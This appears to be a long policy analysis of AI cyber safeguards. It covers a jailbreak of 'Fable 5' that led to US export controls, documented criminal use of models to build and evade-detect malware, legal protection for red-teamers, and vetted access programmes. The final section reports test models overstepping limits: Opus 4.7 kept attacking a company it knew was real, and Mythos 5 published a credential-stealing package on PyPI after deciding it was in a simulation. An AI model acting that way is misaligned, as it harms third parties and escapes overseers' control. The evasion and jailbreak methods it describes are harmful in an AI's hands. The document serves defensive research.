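Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Kessler's account and the press reports can both be true if the call prompted an evaluation, but Anthropic received the government's demand only about a day after Jassy's call, which left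 little time for new testing.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving further details. An administration official said they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

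### Why officials considered the jailbreak serious

Lutnick did not explain in his letter to Anthropic why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He cited export laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to use these powers to control access to an AI model. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

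Sacks gave a fuller defence the next day, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

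Sacks had a point, because a way past the safeguards can be worrying even if the first people to use it get nothing valuable. Others may ask for more. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the concern was the model behind the safeguards rather than the particular vulnerabilities Amazon had used.

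The government probably had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch.

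Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards the company raised questions about its motives, while Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. Because those disputes may have influenced the decision, the suspension is an unreliable guide to how severe the government thought the jailbreak was.

### Why Anthropic and outside experts disagreed

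Anthropic's main argument was that other models could do the same. It gave the code from Amazon's report to several less capable models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All of the models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model it tested.

The company also considered the jailbreak narrow. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei told officials on Friday's calls that a bypass for one behaviour did not pose the same risk as one that removed all the safeguards.

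Moussouris went further and denied there had been any bypass. She called finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Lyons (2026) reported her view in The Register, in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. Lyons also asked the administration for a response but had not received one by publication.

Fable 5 refused one request and then did much the same work when the researchers asked differently, so the claim that nothing was bypassed is hard to accept. Anthropic calls the technique a method of bypassing the safeguards. Moussouris's stronger argument is that the safeguards should not have blocked the first request. Kahn (2026) replies in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process.

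Anthropic's own policy supports parts of both arguments. Its safeguards are meant to allow some discovery of flaws that other tools already find, but to block exploit writing. The one exploit demonstration is therefore harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's description of the whole finding as routine defensive work was a little too favorable to the company.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is useful evidence of what defenders need from a model, but weak evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

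The clearest claim about malware during the dispute concerned a less powerful Claude model that the directive did not cover. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used that model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. He gave too few details for anyone to judge whether the safeguards had failed. If they had, the demonstration would have been closer to a malware-generation failure than anything in Amazon's report.

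### How severe the finding was

Anthropic had not published its severity scale when the dispute began, but the scale's four axes help show where the two sides disagreed. The scores here are estimates based on the public accounts.

| Axis | Likely score | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or close to it, because weaker models reproduced the results | Using the technique to find flaws or write exploits that those models cannot |
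| Breadth | Low: several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration | Success on other offensive tasks, such as writing malware |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain: an ordinary request exposed the flaws, but the scripts took several manual steps | A working attack from one or two requests would raise it; many failed attempts would lower it |
| Discoverability | High: many programmers would make the same request by chance, and the press soon published it | Little, once the technique was public |

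The rating depends mostly on capability gain, because a score of zero makes the finding CJS-0. If the score is even slightly above zero, the scores for ease and discoverability also count, and the finding could rise by a level or more.

Anthropic's comparison supports a score of zero for the results in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have done. The researchers used vulnerabilities that were already known or that they had planted. Weaker models could find these, but the same technique might also have led Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique abilities, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code.

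A simple test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. Testers could try the technique on Fable 5 and count how many of these it finds. Anthropic's low rating would be sound if Fable 5 found almost none, while Sacks would have been right about the danger if it found most of them.

The deciding criterion in the scale is capability gain, on which Anthropic had its best case. That is a reason for caution, but the Frontier Model Forum later gave capability gain a similar role. The administration official who spoke to Axios also compared Mythos with other models, so both sides apparently accepted that a jailbreak's importance depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, although Anthropic compared the outputs and the official compared the underlying models.

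### The new classifier and its cost

On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return first, for selected US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but access is easier to control when a model has few users. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

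Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. As *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) notes, the classifier stops the request but leaves the model's ability intact, so the 99% figure may not hold for a new way of asking.

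Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it, but right that blocking it would make defenders' work harder. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. She replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence.

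Anthropic has not said how many more legitimate requests the classifier blocks. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because requests to fix code are common. If 100 of every million such requests came from attackers, and the classifier blocked 99% of those and 1% of the rest, it would block 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from ordinary programmers.

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would then answer all of them, and it can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit demonstration. For those flaws, the new classifier barely hinders an attacker. It is useful only if the same technique would have unlocked something Opus 4.8 cannot do, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it would have.

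CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic reported the result in its own words and gave no numbers. The result also seems at odds with the suspension. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, yet its researchers apparently thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department acted.

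Outside testers later attacked Fable 5.1, so their results don't measure how well the July classifier worked on Fable 5. Less than three months after the suspension, Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. That permission covered most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but the exploit demonstration would still have been prohibited.

### What could have settled the dispute sooner

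One case can't show how often a disagreement about severity will end in a suspension. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, and its relations with Anthropic were unusually bad. Some of the problems were practical, though, and could recur between parties on better terms.

Amazon did report the jailbreak to Anthropic, so the reporting channel worked to that extent, but Kahn could not establish when Amazon first made contact. Officials had good reason to complain of what one source called a "lack of seriousness" if Anthropic had known for several days and done nothing, but the complaint is weak if it had known for only a few hours. A dated acknowledgement from Anthropic, with a deadline for its assessment, would have shown how long it had known and given Amazon a clear point at which to go to the government.

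Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them.

The two sides also had no shared record of the evidence. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it had to argue from a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that, less than a week after the suspension, a bipartisan group of House members was still asking the administration to explain its decision. Officials could have given Anthropic the prompts, outputs and model version in confidence. The company could then have rerun the attack before the deadline, or at least explained which result it disputed.

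The two sides also had no reviewer they both trusted. Moussouris had relevant experience and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic had chosen her, and Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". CAISI has the technical skill, but it is part of the department that issued the directive. Developers and governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on reviewers before a dispute begins, perhaps including the UK AI Security Institute, which had already tested Fable 5.

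A shared severity scale would have helped only if it came with agreed responses. Otherwise, Anthropic and the government could have agreed that Amazon's finding was CJS-1 and still disagreed about whether Fable 5 should stay online. The institute had gotten Fable 5 to give individual forbidden answers within hours, and Anthropic had said openly that it expected narrow jailbreaks. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about the planned release and did not object. Yet nobody had settled which jailbreaks would justify a new classifier and which would justify withdrawing the model. In its draft, Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures for the most severe cases but says little else about this.

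## Malware misuse seen after release

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 560 accounts that had used Claude to develop malware. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted them among 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Such cases give a rough check on whether outside testers are looking for the failures that criminals exploit.

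So far, the published cases of misuse only partly match what outside testers have tried. In the commissioned tests of 2026, most outside testers tried to bypass the safeguards built for the strongest models and obtain a complete program or exploit. The criminals in the published cases generally used ordinary models, often to build parts of a program or to repair malware they already had.

### Parts of a credential stealer

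OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on Russian-speaking malware developers describes an operator who ran several ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI linked them to criminal groups because the accounts' users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel devoted to those groups.

ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, including exploits and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. But it supplied code for extracting passwords from browsers, running programs in memory and disguising files, and components of a remote-access trojan, which gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. The operator knew Windows well and worked on the same code across many conversations. OpenAI believes the operator put the parts together elsewhere.

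OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the accounts. It disabled them and shared technical indicators with industry partners, but reported no change to its safeguards.

Whether this was a malware-generation failure depends on whether the model's responses are judged separately or together. OpenAI argues that the individual pieces were not inherently malicious and that the model refused clearly malicious requests, which would mean the safeguards mostly worked. But taken together, the conversations gave a criminal substantial help with a credential stealer, which OpenAI's policies forbid.

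OpenAI also found no evidence that the operator gained anything unavailable from public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes misuse in general as criminals adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster". A severity scale based on capability gain might therefore rate this case at or near zero. Anthropic's scale does count large speedups for experts, but nobody has measured how much time this operator saved.

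OpenAI's later reports contain less about malware. Its October 2026 report dealt with covert influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

### Agents that rebuild detected malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the most worrying recent case, which involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones.

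GTG-20006 had its own toolkit, with two families of Windows malware and a program that stole browser passwords. It set up AI agents to check whether security products were detecting these tools. If a product detected the malware, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer flagged, then prepared it for use against victims. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems and helped sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

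Detection normally slows attackers, because they have to rewrite a tool once antivirus companies recognise it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", rewrite their tools faster than defenders can respond. The qualification is fair, since the company gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how long the new version stayed undetected.

Anthropic doesn't say how it found the group. It says that in every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate, but it doesn't specify which safeguards it changed after this case.

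### A backdoor written during a break-in

In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to target European political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers. Anthropic, which calls this person GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained access to at least 14.

Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which worked on at least four sites. On another target, the activist found a way to upload files and built a web shell on the spot, apparently with Claude's help. A web shell is a small script that lets an attacker send commands to a web server. The activist also installed a plugin that collected passwords as people typed them into the site. The activist set the goals, while the agents did much of the reconnaissance, code review and checking of results.

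This malware was small and made for one victim, so it does not look much like the ransomware and worms in Anthropic's test tasks. A safeguard that recognises well-known kinds of malware might miss a short script written halfway through a long session.

The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so anyone checking the account would have seen what looked like activity from a legitimate business. Testers who use their own accounts cannot show whether a developer's monitoring would detect a change of user. As with GTG-20006, Anthropic says it disrupted the activity but does not say what first drew its attention.

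### Malware that calls a model while running

Some malware contacts a language model after it has infected a machine. In late 2025, Google reported that a hacking group it calls FROZENLAKE was using a program named PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware Google had seen do this in a live operation. Google disabled the assets associated with the activity, then strengthened its classifiers and its model so that the model would refuse to assist with such attacks. Google describes its fix more specifically than OpenAI or Anthropic does in the cases above.

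Google later reported that another malware family, HONESTCUE, experimentally used the API of its Gemini model to generate code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. PROMPTSPY, which Google described in May 2026, goes further by using a model to interpret the state of the infected system and generate commands to suit it.

People write the original program and decide what it will request from the model, but nobody needs to be present when it runs. Each request can be short and may resemble ordinary programming, so the safeguards have much less context than in a long conversation with a human attacker. A campaign in which testers type every prompt would miss this kind of misuse.

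### How real misuse compares with test tasks

Anthropic's requirement that testers complete a whole task is a sensible test of whether a novice could get everything from the model. But it is too strict for the OpenAI operator, who could assemble the parts without help, and for GTG-20006, which already had working malware.

The use of models to repair existing malware deserves more attention than it gets. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to refine and debug Windows malware. The models in RMCBench seldom refused requests to complete or translate existing malware. A criminal who has the rest of the program may need only the missing lines, even though such requests look unimportant when the user is a novice.

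Defence evasion is another gap in the published tests of Fable 5, which cover it only in the unnamed partner's single requests. Guru and colleagues found defence evasion in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts they studied, and 64.7% used AI to disguise files or code. GTG-20006's agents kept changing a program until security products stopped detecting it, and no tester is reported to have asked Fable 5 to do the same.

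The interface used in the commissioned tests matches real misuse. About 80% of the accounts studied by Guru and colleagues had misused Claude Code, so agentic tests are closer to current practice than sets of single questions. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts had higher risk scores on average, so a tester who copied only the most common requests would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

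Criminals who used Opus also met looser safeguards than the outside firms did in June, so those tests provide little evidence about the defences in place during most of the misuse documented in Anthropic's September report. None of the malicious cyber activity in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic partly credits those models' safeguards, and it may be right, but Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two of the nine months covered, and criminals could also do a great deal with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

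Chat logs from attackers' machines suggest that those defences were weak. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that Cisco's Talos security group had collected from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. In one case the model objected to a user building a tool for knocking websites offline, but the tool was already finished.

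Skill still made a large difference. Novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but had few functions, and they struggled to improve them, while experts got far more out of the same kind of model. A red-teaming campaign that hires only experts will therefore overestimate what novices can achieve, and one that measures only how much a model helps novices will miss the larger gains to experts.

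It is less clear how much criminals rely on open-weight models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos logs used mostly closed models. But Talos collected the logs from tools that normally connect to closed models, so the sample was likely to favour those models. Biasini also saw one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

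Some attackers combine frontier models with models they run locally. In November 2026, Google described a server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several frontier models and to others that ran locally. The system compared the code of web applications before and after a security update, wrote an exploit for the flaw it found, and launched it without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google could study the system because the operator had left the server exposed. To imitate such a system, testers would need permission to pass work to another model after one model blocks a request, and a rule for deciding which model did the important part.

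### What the published cases leave out

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and careless criminals are easier to detect than careful ones. Suppose equal numbers of each use a model, and the developer catches half of the careless ones and one in 20 of the careful ones. Careless criminals would then make up 91% of the cases caught. Testers who imitated those cases would spend most of their time on methods that monitoring already catches.

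Published cases are also selected. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most "notable and novel" it had found, so they are not typical misuse. The 832 accounts in the earlier study are a broader sample, but Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to classify their techniques. An account that asked for only one small repair might not have qualified. The 560 malware developers are therefore a minimum count, and 67% is their share of this sample, not of all cyber misuse.

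Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI has increasingly found attackers who appear to use several companies' models, and it couldn't verify what the Russian-speaking operator did outside ChatGPT. A request that looks minor in one company's logs could be for the last missing part of a program built with another company's model.

Outsiders can seldom check who was behind an account, but other companies' reports sometimes offer partial evidence. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report in July on the method GTG-20006 used to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on Korean-language accounts cites technical indicators that overlap with a report by the security company Trellix. Such overlaps make it more likely that the campaigns were real, but they don't confirm how much the model contributed, so readers have to trust the company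 that holds the conversations on that point. The Talos logs are valuable because they come from the attackers' side, although they are also limited to people who carelessly exposed them.

### From a threat report to a tester's brief

Even an incomplete record of misuse can improve the next test. The organisers can turn each case into a task that keeps the attacker's method but leaves out the real victim and the original malware.

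| Misuse seen | Possible test task | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a stealer built across conversations | Request a fixed list of parts over several days and accounts | Whether the parts form a working program, and whether monitoring connects the requests |
| Agents that rebuild detected malware | Repair a harmless stand-in each time a detector flags it | How many rounds the model completes before a block |
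| A web shell written during a break-in | Attack a practice network where the need for a new tool arises partway through | Whether the safeguards stop the tool or only the later steps |
| Malware that calls a model | Have a program send short requests with no person present | Whether the safeguards recognise the pattern without a long conversation |

The organisers would then have to decide how much time to give each task. Guru and colleagues provide a starting point by matching misuse to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that Microsoft's red team also uses. A developer could compare records of misuse with records of red-team tests to see which common or high-risk techniques nobody had tested.

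A brief that only listed techniques from the catalogue would leave out AI agents that run many stages of an attack, because the catalogue has no entry for them. Guru and colleagues illustrate this with GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the company detected the group in September 2025, after it had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. GTG-1002 used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it got the maximum risk score because Claude carried out so much of the operation.

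Developers already document part of this process. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used their findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes, much as Google did after PROMPTSTEAL. They don't mention giving the findings to outside testers. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes a user who splits work across sessions and accounts. This closely resembles its 2025 malware case, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the case shaped the threat model. A developer could make the connection clear by naming the misuse case that each task for outside testers imitates. It should also include some tasks that aren't based on known cases, since the criminals it has failed to catch may be working differently.

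## Legal protection, vetted access and containment of tests

A researcher who copies a criminal's methods on a live model looks like a criminal to the model's developer. Someone who requests an infostealer one part at a time from several accounts, to test whether monitoring detects the requests, breaks the same rules as a criminal who wants to use it. Testers under contract have the developer's permission, but other researchers depend on whatever protection the developer chooses to offer.

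### What an uninvited tester risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer's rules deter honest researchers. The usage policy lists what people may not ask for, and the terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract. The developer can then close the account or sue. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, among others, prohibited jailbreaks.

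The most immediate risk to researchers is losing their account, which they often need for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed.

Lawsuits are a more distant threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on AI models is complicated, and they cite no developer that had sued a researcher for a jailbreak. Their nearest example is OpenAI's allegation, in its copyright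 dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into the company's model amounted to hacking.

The evidence that these risks change behaviour comes mostly from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. All of them had chosen to do such research, so the sample excludes anyone the risks had deterred entirely. The conversations show that some researchers worry about these risks, but not how common the worry is.

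Two of the effects they describe would be especially damaging for malware testing. Some researchers choose milder attacks, such as testing text answers without tools, although a model needs tools to build and debug a working program. Others study models they can download, because nobody can close their account, but results from these models are a poor guide to the layered safeguards of a hosted one such as Fable 5.

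### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the work as authorised under computer-misuse law and waive any terms that prohibit it. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal and restore any account it had penalised by mistake.

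In return, researchers would have to stay within the agreed systems, avoid harming anyone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would extend to requests for outputs that the usage policy forbids, such as ransomware.

A fixed period of secrecy works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because close variations of a jailbreak may still work after a fix. A malware researcher could instead publish the task, the effort it took and the result after 90 days, and withhold the technique until it stops working.

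Someone other than the developer would also have to judge whether the researcher acted in good faith, because researchers can't rely on a promise that a company may withdraw after seeing an embarrassing result. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith.

Even a generous promise would cover only the developer's own civil claims. Prosecutors could still bring charges, although the US Department of Justice has had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security research. The developer also can't waive the rights of a company whose server the malware reaches, so that company could still sue the tester. In either case, the developer can do no more than confirm publicly that the researcher acted in good faith, which the proposal asks it to do.

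Developers have reason to hesitate, because a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify, so malicious users would face the same risks as before.

Judging people afterwards is a good answer for the legal promise. A ransomware gang doesn't worry much about a breach-of-contract suit, and it would struggle to show that it had reported its jailbreak promptly. The answer is weaker for the technical promise, because if the account stays open in the meantime, a criminal can get working code before being judged.

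Longpre and colleagues recognise that the hard part of a technical safe harbour is telling researchers from malicious users. They suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's API keys and take responsibility for misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. For malware, appeals look safer because the account stays closed while someone checks the claim. Attackers would also have reason to steal research keys. The activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign using keys stolen from ordinary customers.

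### What developers promise now

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is for researchers who report vulnerabilities in the company's systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to write wiper malware is a different kind of finding, because the researcher has not broken into any system.

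Anthropic announced its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without mentioning protection from account bans or lawsuits. HackerOne has its own standard safe-harbour text, which Longpre and colleagues cite as one basis for their proposal. A researcher would still need to check whether a particular programme's rules cover requests for malware.

Participants should expect the safeguards to block their requests, but a ban is a more serious problem. An independent researcher who triggers the classifiers hundreds of times in a week will look like an attacker in the logs, and it would take Anthropic very little effort to clearly promise a quick appeal.

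### Who qualifies for vetted access

Developers have put more effort into identifying trusted users and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI started *Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could show that they defended systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The table shows Anthropic's tiers as of early December and OpenAI's levels as of June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

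| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant to unblock |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
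| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, secure code review, testing patches |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Applicants who pass stronger checks | Authorised red-teaming and penetration testing |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An established testing firm must also show a credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without a credential can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a redacted report or client reference.

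Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team Access decisions past their target. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together.

Anthropic has changed its treatment of malware since the summer. In July, it listed ransomware development among the activities that an ordinary application to the programme could not unblock. By December, the activities it prohibited in every tier included extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, but Red Team Access allowed "offensive tool development". A vetted team can therefore probably write some kinds of malware for an authorised exercise. It is less clear whether the team could get a program that encrypts a folder of dummy files, which would involve no extortion but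 would otherwise be ransomware.

OpenAI's list of possible work includes investigating how to evade detection, which Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 prohibit outright. Under both schemes, the models still refuse some requests from approved users.

Both companies expect their safeguards to miss some misuse. In its application form, OpenAI says that its extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for abuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. But organisations already exempt from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption in the programme, so Anthropic can see less of what some approved users do.

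### Realism and the researchers left out

Vetted access makes tests of a model's capability more realistic. A penetration tester can run a whole authorised attack with fewer interruptions and see what a criminal would gain from a model whose safeguards had failed. Because the test measures capability, a working backdoor written under Red Team Access would not count as a malware-generation failure.

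Vetted access can still help with safeguard tests, because a firm could try the same malware tasks with approved access and with the ordinary version of the model. Until recently, an outsider could make this comparison only if the developer supplied a special version. It is unclear whether the companies would accept such research as a reason to apply, since both schemes are mainly for people protecting their own or their clients' systems.

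Independent researchers get much less access. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier, which excludes the offensive work. A university can apply as an organisation, but an academic group that studies malware doesn't fit easily into any of the four kinds of applicant Anthropic describes for Red Team Access: in-house red teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams.

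A researcher's nationality or location may matter as much as their skill. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. These are reasonable concerns about a powerful hacking tool, but a good researcher can do nothing about them. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, a criterion vague enough to favour people it already knows. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that access programmes tended to reward connections.

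The terms of vetted access can also increase participants' legal risk, which a safe harbour would reduce. OpenAI's contract for its scheme makes participants cover the company's costs if someone uses their credentials in breach of the rules and a third party then makes a claim. The ordinary limits on a customer's liability don't apply. The clause refers to "any use" of the credentials, which could include use by a thief. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a two-person testing firm.

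Strict vetting seems justified for anyone who wants the safeguards lowered, because the consequences of approving a criminal are so serious. But people looking for malware-generation failures need the safeguards on, so they can use the public version and mainly lack assurance that the developer won't ban them for trying. Developers could offer that assurance to far more people than they could approve for Red Team Access, without lowering any safeguards.

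### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, the cyber tests that did the most damage were official ones. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

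All six involved environments belonging to Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into another machine on a fictional network and retrieving a hidden piece of data.

These were capability tests, in which the models kept their refusal training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, pointed this out in CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The incidents are therefore no evidence of how hard it is to get malware out of Fable 5. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but it doesn't describe a test confirming this.

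The incident Anthropic considers most serious involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry that programmers install Python code from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security checks removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package stole that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

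Early in that run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic warns against reading too much into these differences, because the three models faced different situations.

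Other developers had used Irregular too. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta and OpenAI also named the firm's environment as the source of their incidents. Google disclosed a case in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests.

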